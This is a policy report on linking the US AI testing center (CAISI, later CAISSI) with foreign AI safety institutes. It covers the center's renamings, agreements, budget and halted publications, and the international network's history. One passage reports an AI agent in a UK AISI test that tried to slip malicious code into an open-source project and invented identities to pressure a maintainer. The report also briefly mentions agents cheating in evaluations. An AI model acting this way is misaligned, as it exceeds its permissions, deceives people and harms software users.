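# Linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to foreign AI safety institutes

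## What OpenAI proposed and which bodies it would connect

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the office in the US Commerce Department that tests advanced artificial intelligence. About ten other governments have bodies of the same general kind, which usually go by the name of AI safety institutes. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs at OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, suggested that connecting CAISI with those institutes could be one way to build a global body for governing AI. The United States would lead it, and China might belong to it. By then CAISI had already worked with nine foreign counterparts for a year and a half, in a network that the United States founded, so a good deal depends on what the suggestion would add. (In autumn 2026 CAISI took a new name, which heads its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and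 Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.)

### The briefing of 13 May 2026

Lehane raised the idea on a Wednesday, while answering a question about President Donald Trump's summit with President Xi Jinping at a briefing for reporters in OpenAI's Washington offices. Trump had landed in Beijing earlier that day, on the first state visit to China by a US leader in nine years, and would meet Xi within hours. Bloomberg reported Lehane's reply, and Claims Journal carries the full story as *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026).

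Only two of Lehane's remarks appear there as direct quotes. Lehane said AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues", which makes sense given that the summit agenda included rare earths and farm purchases. Lehane also saw an opportunity "to really start to build something up globally", in which countries "including China, potentially participate".

Everything more definite is Bloomberg's paraphrase, including American leadership of the body, its likeness to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the sentence about CAISI, which presents linking institutes as one way to establish such an organization. The IAEA sets nuclear safety standards, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and has China as a member. The paraphrase may well be faithful, but the "potentially" in Lehane's own words is weaker than the story's opening line, which has China as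 a member of the proposed body. Later retellings went further. The Express Tribune's *AI meets geopolitics* (2026) attributed to Bloomberg a plan for China as a "co-equal stakeholder". Bloomberg had not reported such a plan, and it is hard to reconcile with American leadership.

It is hard to tell how much the Chinese part of the idea mattered to OpenAI. Three weeks later, OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called on "democratic nations" to develop compatible safety frameworks. Lehane returned to international standards in two posts, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) in July and *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) in September, but didn't mention China in either.

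Nearly all of the design remained open. Bloomberg did not report which other countries would join or on what terms, who would pay, or whether the body would be based on a treaty or a looser arrangement. In the remarks it reported, Lehane did not say whether the body could inspect companies, bind governments or only advise them.

The White House did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and its officials had previously indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. OpenAI had nonetheless already floated in Washington the idea of linking the institutes, and some developments favored it. Anthropic, a rival developer, had shaken up White House policy by announcing that its Mythos model posed a potential global cyber risk. Before the delegation left for Beijing, US officials said they would explore a regular channel for talking to China about AI. But American developers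 were complaining that Chinese companies unfairly used the outputs of US models to build cheaper rivals with fewer guardrails. According to Claims Journal, OpenAI, whose proposal would include China, was among the developers complaining.

### Institutes, frontier models and evaluations

An AI safety institute is a government body, or one with a government mandate, that studies and tests advanced AI systems. The founding members of the international network described themselves as "technical organisations" in their mission statement, which Canada's industry department (ISED) publishes as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Many institutes no longer have "safety" in their names. Britain's, which dates from November 2023, is now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

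Governments disagree about how broad an AI safety institute's remit should be. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes the debate in Germany, which decided in June 2026 to create an institute. The digital industry association Bitkom wants it to study threats from the most advanced models to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favor a remit that extends to privacy, employment, healthcare and policing. Two institutes with such different remits could have little to test together.

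The models at issue are frontier models, meaning those among the most capable in existence at the time, so a model can stop being one when more capable models appear. People use a model as part of a larger system that includes instructions, tools and safeguards. Testing the model alone may not reliably show how the full system will behave, and vice versa.

An evaluation is a planned test of what a model or system can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. To test the safeguards, evaluators leave them on and try to get past them. But to find out whether a model could help someone break into a power grid, they need it to answer without refusing, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model has the skill. Developers therefore often give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards for national security tests, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google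 DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

Either way, the evaluator has to choose prompts, tools and settings that bring out what the model can do, a process specialists call elicitation. A low score may come from a weak model, or from an evaluator who gave a strong model poor tools and too little time.

Testing carries its own risks. Wählisch reports that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a UK AISI test in July 2026. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a maintainer into approving it. UK AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored it. Its staff found and disclosed the behavior.

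Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the developer makes a model available. The main reason to test then is that the developer can still strengthen safeguards, restrict access or warn those who would have to defend against misuse. After release, some of these options are gone, and almost all are gone for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The argument for government testing is that governments know things companies do not, and OpenAI points to their classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defense. For example, a company can ask its model questions about a pathogen but may not know which answers would be new to a weapons program.

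OpenAI is an interested party. In the same paper, it asks Congress to require a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. It also wants a statutory deadline for the evaluation, the freedom to release without penalty if CAISI misses it, and federal law that overrides state laws on the same risks. CAISI would recommend changes but could not block a release. Government testing may be valuable, but this version would place little burden on developers.

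Some pre-release testing was already under way when Lehane spoke. Eight days earlier, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, had announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before deployment. CAISI said it had done more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. UK AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Wählisch sees this reliance as a reason for institutes to hold back criticism, because one that criticizes a company too forcefully may lose access to its next model.

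### The network that already existed

In Bloomberg's paraphrase, Lehane spoke of connecting CAISI with institutes "being created around the world", but an international network that includes CAISI had already begun in November 2024. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the group under an earlier name. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024). In December 2025 the Network dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from its name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the British government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations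 driven forward* (2025).

Since the link already exists, the proposal must mean reviving the Network, enlarging it or giving it powers. Revival is the weakest reading, because the Network is still working. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met in Seoul in July 2026, two months after the briefing, and completed their first guidance document for outside evaluators. A revival could restore US leadership of the Network, but only if Washington wanted back a role that Britain now largely fills.

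The proposal implies enlarging the group, since China is not a member. India, which has an institute, is not a member either, and Germany is not a member in its own right. But three months before the briefing, NIST said that one aim of US participation was to "counter authoritarian influence". Inviting China would be hard to reconcile with that aim.

The comparison with the atomic energy agency suggests standards with some authority, whereas the Network publishes advice on how to test. OpenAI wrote in its June paper that "the emerging network of AI safety institutes" could build shared technical understanding and, in time, help governments assess whether agreed safeguards are working in practice. That role is closer to verification than anything in the Seoul guidance, but it is much weaker than the power to order a company to stop. The new elements in Lehane's answer are therefore China and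 authority, and Lehane gave almost no detail on either.

### What linking would involve

"Linking" covers several jobs, and it is quite possible to do some of them well and never get to the others:

1. Settle who the partners are. Institutes differ in mandate, and a mandate can change with a government, as CAISI's did in 2025 when the Trump administration gave it a new name and put more weight on American competitiveness. A partnership fails at this stage if the partner no longer does the work for which the others joined.
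2. Test together. Several institutes run agreed tests on the same model and compare results. Differences are useful if the testers can trace them to a prompt or a setting, and much less so if nobody can explain them.
3. Agree on methods. This means common ways of choosing tasks, eliciting capabilities, scoring answers and keeping records. Without them, a reassuring result from one institute gives another very little to rely on.
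4. Share models and findings. A company that lends an unreleased model to one government has not thereby agreed to lend it to nine more. Some findings are also dangerous to pass around. Canada's institute argues for openness about an evaluation's purpose and method, with "selective disclosure" where the details could help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard, as AISI summarizes it.
5. Admit members. Each new government widens the reach of common methods and adds to the number of people who know where the models are weak. With China the gain and the risk are both at their largest.
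6. Add authority. Someone has to be able to act on a bad result, whether through national law, a treaty or conditions on access to the technology. Otherwise an institute can find a dangerous capability and then watch the release go ahead.

The jobs get politically harder in roughly that order. Technical staff can settle a scoring rule at a workshop, but heads of government, and probably legislatures, would have to decide whether to seat China or to bind companies in several countries at once. The later jobs also depend on the earlier ones. If a joint body could delay a model's release, the developer would contest the test behind the decision, so the body would need methods that its members had already agreed to trust.

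## The US center: its names, powers and limits

A foreign institute that partners with the United States works with a small office inside NIST that has about $10 million a year and no statutory basis. The Biden administration created the office in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, and it became CAISSI in autumn 2026. The first renaming came with new priorities. The second mostly changed the wording, but it came in a year when the center went through two directors, had to stop publishing its model reviews and began to answer to the White House.

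### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described the Biden-era institute as "a testing ground of sorts" for new models. The institute worked with companies on evaluation and standards and had bipartisan support. Its testing was voluntary from the start. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that leading developers agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines on tests and transparency reports.

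The institute lost standing before its name changed. In early 2025 the new administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris, and it narrowly escaped deep cuts by DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting team. At the end of May, Axios reported that it would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but in June the Commerce Department announced a name without "safety" in it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

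The department announced a list of tasks along with the name, and SSTI, a nonprofit that follows American technology policy, reported on it. NIST now publishes a very similar list, with "SI" in place of "AI". None of its six items contains the word "safety".

Many of the center's listed tasks continue the institute's work. The center writes guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and signs voluntary testing agreements with developers. It also works on evaluation methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. The range of dangers it covers has narrowed. The center leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security, and is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. The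 examples don't include a model escaping its developer's control. But the staff seem to interpret the mandate broadly, since the center's research blog has an article on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

CAISI's international tasks have no equivalent in Axios and ABC News reports on the Biden years. CAISI evaluates adversaries' AI systems as well as American ones, tracks the adoption of foreign systems, and assesses the state of international competition. It looks for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems. It also represents American interests abroad, "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and works with NIST staff toward US "dominance" of international standards.

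That last task is awkward for a network of institutes because the European Union belongs to the Network and also has binding rules for the developers of large models, most of whom are American. CAISI is therefore supposed to develop tests with the EU while guarding against at least some of the ways the EU might use the results. None of the six tasks is to cooperate with foreign institutes as such.

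Still, the mandate gives the center a reason to take part. One of the five focus areas NIST (2026) presented for CAISI in March 2026 was to "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI". If other governments accept test methods that Americans helped to write, American companies may face fewer separate checks in each market. A partner can work with that motive, provided it remembers that the motive is largely commercial and might not last if a result hurts an American company.

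### Agreements, tests and money

CAISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer lets it. OpenAI and Anthropic have had relationships with the center since it was the AI Safety Institute, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting. The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI cover pre-release testing, post-release assessment and targeted research, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center had renegotiated to fit directives from the Commerce Secretary.

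A change of government altered the terms of the agreements but did not end them. The total of more than 40 evaluations by that spring suggests that voluntary testing works well enough while companies see some advantage in it. The center cannot compel a company to hand over a model or delay a release, so nobody knows how voluntary testing would work with a company that expected a bad result.

The center also relies on outside help. In February 2025 it announced a joint research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems. The first product came out in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 chemistry questions called DualChem. The questions cover ordinary-looking tasks, such as synthesizing a compound, where the same process could produce something useful or harmful. The government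 chose chemistry as the subject, experts curated the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although researchers had expected them to. Even when models recognized a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it.

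Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. This makes the test more trustworthy but harder to share with nine other governments, because each additional copy raises the risk of a leak.

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center in fiscal 2026. ABC News puts this at about an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which implies a British budget of roughly $80 million. Britain therefore has far more money for testing frontier models, even though most of the companies developing them are in the United States, and this imbalance affects any plan for American leadership.

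### The June order and the halt to publication

In April 2026 the administration hired a new director for the center and fired that person within days, and Chris Fall took over. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the center, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The officials were Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Their invitation helps to explain what happened in June.

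On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order calls for a framework in which developers can voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, and Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) treated the change as a concession to industry. The order is largely about cybersecurity. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies must prioritize defending national security, military and civilian government systems.

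Three officials outside the Commerce Department received the central job: the Treasury Secretary; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence; and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, summarized their duties in a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). They are to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when sharing the assessments with developers and researchers is appropriate.

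Gizmodo reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The word "classified" in the order may be the more important change for foreign institutes. CAISI's own evaluations are unclassified, so in principle it can discuss them with any member of the Network. Classified results have to be shared through other channels. Britain, Canada and Australia might see some of them through their long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, but Kenya probably would not.

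A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. The center would continue evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. The White House told the newspaper only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

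The halt has at least two plausible explanations. Officials had become more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and a detailed public report on what a model can do might help someone do either. But the Journal also described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a dispute over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Both explanations may be true. If security was the only reason, the center could have kept publishing shortened reports, much as Canada's institute recommends for sensitive findings.

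The halt was also only partial. NIST's page on the center features a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the Journal's report. The center could therefore still publish about a Chinese competitor when its reviews of American models had apparently stopped. This is consistent with the security explanation, because a report on a model that is already public reveals less.

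Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 30 June and asked them to let CAISI publish again. Budd argued mainly on grounds of competition, saying that independent researchers and testing organizations build on open findings, and that CAISI's public work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd welcomed the NSA's part in the new arrangements and asked for publication only "to the extent possible", which leaves the administration wide discretion to withhold results on American models. In August, according to ABC News, members of Congress asked about the missing reports.

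Fall had resigned by then, after three months in the job. The departure left federal AI oversight without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director of the center as well (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The center still had no permanent director in November.

The testing framework that the June order called for came in August, but the administration did not publish it. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Reuters reported that the center plays a role in the framework but did not say what the role is. Foreign institutes that want to fit their own pre-release tests around the American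 ones therefore can't tell from public documents which models the framework covers, or whether it leaves time for a second government to run tests before release.

### A third name and a move toward the White House

On 29 September Trump signed the order that led to the center's present name, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that technology executives signed a separate accord at the same time. Trump had proposed the term to the UN General Assembly only about a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had then held a poll on social media.

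The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Super intelligence (SI) means whatever US law already defines as AI, so the center's subject did not change. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence*, first put online in 2017, had the new term by the afternoon after the signing. The center changed its name between then and 12 October, when Reuters was calling it CAISSI.

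Reuters also reported that day that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Earlier in October, Trump had made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, the administration's "AI czar", to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead.

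By November the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that the administration will politicize judgments on matters as serious as bioweapons and could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in this area. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

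The critics have the stronger evidence so far, although some of it predates the move. Cairncross helped to stop the public reports in June, while the center's staff still sat in the Commerce Department. The center's independence was therefore already limited before the move, and the new arrangement mostly makes an existing line of command easier to see. The argument for the move is that a test result is of little use if nobody with authority reads it, and officials inside the White House are more likely to be heard before a release than officials at a standards agency. More money would depend on Congress under either arrangement.

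The arrangement also makes it less clear who can commit the center to anything. A foreign institute seeking an agreement could approach the acting director at NIST, the Commerce Secretary, the two White House officials or the AI czar, and might well need the consent of several of them.

### The bill to put the center into law

Congress could settle some of this by giving the center a statute. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, by 29 votes to none. The bill would create a Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring both the initials CAISI and the term "AI". The Commerce Secretary would have to establish the center within NIST no later than 60 days after enactment (House Science Committee, 2026). Staff could still talk to the White House every day, but it would be harder for a president to abolish the center or move it out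 of NIST.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorize $20 million a year for the center from fiscal 2027 through 2032, twice the present level. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. Even the larger sum would only have been permission to spend, because Congress provides the money through separate appropriations each year.

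The center's powers would hardly change. Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, notes that testing would be voluntary for companies and that the center could not regulate them. Foreign partners would gain a more durable counterpart, but it still could not order developers to cooperate.

An earlier bill for such a center cleared the same committee in September 2024, with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). That bill, whose stated purpose still included evaluating the "safety" of AI systems, never became law. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a related bill in February 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To establish artificial intelligence standards, metrics, and evaluation tools* (2026).

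As of early August, the latest recorded action on H.R. 9363 was the committee vote. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would combine a statute for the center with federal preemption of many state AI laws. Preemption is much more contentious than the center itself, so combining them could delay the statute, which nearly everyone supports. Time is also short, because any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

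### What a foreign institute would get

A foreign institute needs continuity from a partner because comparable tests take months to design, and the people who agreed on them have to be there to run them. On paper, CAISI offers little continuity. It has changed its name twice, lost two directors within four months, and depends on the goodwill of whichever administration is in office. Its technical work has been more stable. The agreement with Scale began when the center was still the AI Safety Institute and produced its first benchmark under the center's third name. The relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic have lasted through a change of president. A foreign institute can probably rely on the American staff to finish a joint project, but it can be much less sure that the administration will want another.

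The center has little authority to share its findings. It can explain its methods, but developers control access to their unreleased models, and the NSA director controls access to the classified cyber assessments. The center has a mandate to evaluate but no clear right to decide who sees its other findings, as the June halt showed. A partner would be wise to get the terms of sharing in writing before a joint test begins, signed by someone who can overrule Cairncross or has his agreement.

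The center's record is most uneven on publishable results. It still publishes on methods, so ABC News's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. Late in 2026 NIST listed guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and evaluation of models, and a draft on measuring "uplift", which is how much a model helps a person beyond what that person already knows. Foreign institutes can help shape the draft by submitting comments until 22 February 2027. But to compare their own results on a new OpenAI or Anthropic model with the center's, they will probably have to ask the center for its results privately.

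## The international network: members, purpose and new name

Nine of the governments that might ask CAISI for its unpublished results already belong to the Network, as CAISI does. Membership does not oblige CAISI to answer them. In 2024 the founders agreed on a mission and a list of tasks, but they published no rules for sharing results and put off deciding how to run the group.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

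The Network grew out of the AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed on the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published online. They announced a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" and said that its work "may include" sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring accidents, building evaluations and data sets, and keeping the research secure.

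Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, announced the Network at the same summit, according to NIST's *Inaugural Convening of International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco* (2024). Germany and Italy had joined the Seoul statement but did not become founding members. In September, Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken confirmed Kenya as the last founding member. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports the change in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) but gives no reason for it. Technical capacity is an unlikely explanation, because Kenya had not said clearly whether it would set up an institute. Geography is more plausible, because the group otherwise had no African member and was about to promise to engage "all regions of the world".

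The Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November. TIME reported that Raimondo told participants it was not smart to advance AI as fast as possible "just because we can". The American fact sheet, NIST's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, adds a commercial motive, saying the United States hoped to avoid "a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". The Biden administration therefore held a milder form of the Trump administration's later wish to spare American companies foreign rules.

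On the second day the ten members launched the Network with a mission statement, which ISED published. It has four areas of work:

- Research: study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- Testing: work toward common best practices, possibly through joint exercises and by sharing results from national evaluations.
- Guidance: find shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
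- Inclusion: give countries at all levels of development information and technical tools, so that more of them can take part.

Each of the four comes with an "as appropriate" or a "where appropriate". A member that keeps a result to itself breaks no promise.

The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent, reproducible and "actionable". The United States became the first chair. The fact sheet left "governance, structure, and meeting cadence" for discussion at the meeting.

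Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million at the launch for work on synthetic content, which is AI-generated material such as fake sexual images or the fake voices used in fraud. USAID, the American aid agency, offered $3.8 million, though this also covered broader AI work in its partner countries. The Knight Foundation offered $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and Australia about $1.4 million a year. The rest came from the Omidyar Network and the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropies support. The total counts only one year of the Korean and Australian money, and would be nearly $17 million with all four Korean years. None of the pledges was for running the Network. The Trump administration closed USAID in 2025, so the agency may never have spent all of its share.

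The most sensitive testing stayed outside the ten-member Network from the start. The fact sheet also announced a US-only taskforce to test models for nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber dangers. The Network's first joint test used a Meta model that anyone could download, and covered general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.

### Ten members with unequal powers

Most figures in the table below come from CSIS's late 2024 comparison, and some are certainly out of date. The US budget figure is for fiscal 2026.

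| Member | Body that takes part | Does it test models? | Can it regulate? | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | In joint exercises, with outside research groups | No | – |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Planned in 2024 | No | C$50 million (about US$36 million), period not stated |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | Planned in 2024 | Yes, under the AI Act | About 50 staff expected in its safety unit |
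| France | INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security | Works on testing methods | No | – |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, in a government technology agency | Planned in 2024 | No | – |
| Kenya | No institute at the launch | – | No | – |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, in a state-funded research institute | Planned in 2024 | No | $1.8 million a year pledged for synthetic content alone |
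| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at Nanyang Technological University | Yes | No | – |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, in the science ministry | Yes, including unreleased models | No | About £50 million a year in 2024 |
| United States | CAISI, in NIST | Yes, including unreleased models | No | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 |

Where the last column has a dash, the best guide is CSIS's report that budgets were generally around $10 million a year, and that the more established institutes had 20 to 30 staff. Australia and Kenya had no institute at the launch, but the Australian government announced one in November 2025. For fiscal 2025, the Biden administration requested an increase of $47.7 million for the US institute and related AI work, which would have made the American figure much higher and closer to Britain's.

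These differences restrict joint work, partly by limiting which models all the members can test. Britain and the United States have the main agreements for testing unreleased models, and the developers made those agreements with particular governments. A test involving all ten members will therefore usually have to use a model that is already public.

The European Union is the only member whose representative enforces law on advanced AI. A developer that voluntarily gives CAISI access to a model may not want the results to reach an office that can investigate the developer. CAISI, which has a mandate to resist burdensome foreign rules, also has reason to keep the most interesting findings out of what the network's ten members share, even if technical staff at every institute would like to see them.

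CSIS, in a study that had financial support from Microsoft, treated the European presence in the Network as a reason for the United States to take part. The AI Office had to develop codes of practice for frontier developers, nearly all of them American, and might borrow from the Network's methods. The European code has also influenced the Network (NAAIMES). *Best Practice* (2026), the Network's first guidance, notes the code's requirement that evaluations be valid and reproducible. An American company that follows the guidance may therefore find it a little easier to comply with European requirements. CSIS probably had this benefit in mind, but with more American control over the content.

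Staff numbers also limit cooperation, since an institute of 25 people can't send a biologist, a security specialist and an engineer to every joint project. CSIS suggested that the stronger institutes take on more while members such as Kenya and Australia contribute in specialized ways. In *Safer together*, a proposal from before the San Francisco meeting, the policy nonprofit The Future Society also saw advantages in specialization but warned against relying on a partner for critical work, since a political shift could end the collaboration. CAISI gave a mild example of this risk when it stopped publishing its model reviews in June 2026. A partner that had left cyber testing to CAISI would have learned the results only if it received a private briefing.

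The Future Society also proposed mutual recognition, under which every institute would recognize tests done by the others, so developers would face fewer repeated tests. But the institutes have different jobs. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* points out that the bodies in Brussels and Singapore must balance safety against promoting innovation and the use of AI. CAISI must also serve American competitiveness. Accepting another institute's result means accepting its judgment about which dangers were worth testing for, and the mission statement does not commit members to do that.

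### San Diego and the new name

The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025. It was their first meeting since British and American name changes had "stirred speculation", according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes to meet for first time since name changes*. The United States attended. Kenya is missing from the participant list published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

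In early December the members met again in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, with CAISI as host. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government attributed the "re-focus" to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) summarizes a statement in which UK AISI emphasized working together on test methods.

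The language has changed considerably since 2024. The mission statement from that year contains the word "safety" more than a dozen times and "risks" seven times. The British announcement a year later uses "safety" only in the old name and does not use "risks" at all. In 2024 the members wanted to "suggest solutions to address those risks in order to minimize harm". The later announcement said the Network had brought them together to build "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI".

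The network used some of the newer vocabulary from the start. Its mission statement mentions trust, innovation and sharing the benefits of AI, and lists test methods as one of four areas. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the American institute, told CSIS that "safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". The 2025 announcement keeps trust, adoption and innovation but drops safety.

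The comparison is imperfect because ten members agreed on the 2024 text, while one government's press office issued the other. The members do not seem to have published a new mission statement. However, their joint guidance of July 2026 opens much like the British announcement, with the need to "build trust and support confident adoption", so the new language is not only the British government's.

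The refocus also seems to have affected the work. In San Francisco the members had agreed on a shared scientific basis for assessing risk. After San Diego, they and the industry participants still disagreed about whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. There are good reasons not to require a risk model for every test, since many useful benchmarks measure ordinary skill. But an institute that measures a capability without considering how it could hurt anyone is doing something narrower than the founders described. Inclusion fared better, as the members agreed after San Diego that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

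### Why "safety" went

Only the scientific explanation is supported by documents. The official announcement gave it, and Hersey and Yoo (2025) at MLex saw a draft document that gave the same reason, a "re-focus". The Network's output since then is consistent with this, as it is largely advice on how to measure things. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also presented the change as scientific. But a group can concentrate on measurement without changing its name, so this explanation accounts better for the wording of the new name than for the decision to drop the old one.

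A second explanation is that the other members wanted to keep the United States in the Network. This is an inference, and no public document shows that the US government asked for the change, but the circumstantial evidence is fairly good. The Trump administration had removed "safety" from its own institute's name six months before the San Diego meeting, and it would have been awkward for CAISI to host a network of "AI Safety Institutes". NIST has also removed the word from the name of its research consortium, which now concentrates on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption", language very close to the Network's new vocabulary.

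The third possible explanation for the new name is British priorities. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* noted that Britain's own institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security. Britain became the network's coordinator and presumably did not want to defend a word it had dropped at home. But if Britain had dictated the new name, one might expect it to include "security".

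The first two explanations are probably both right. The members were already working together on measurement, and the European Commission and the Trump administration could cooperate on it without agreeing about what AI safety requires. But outsiders can no longer tell from the name what the measurement is for.

### How the Network runs itself

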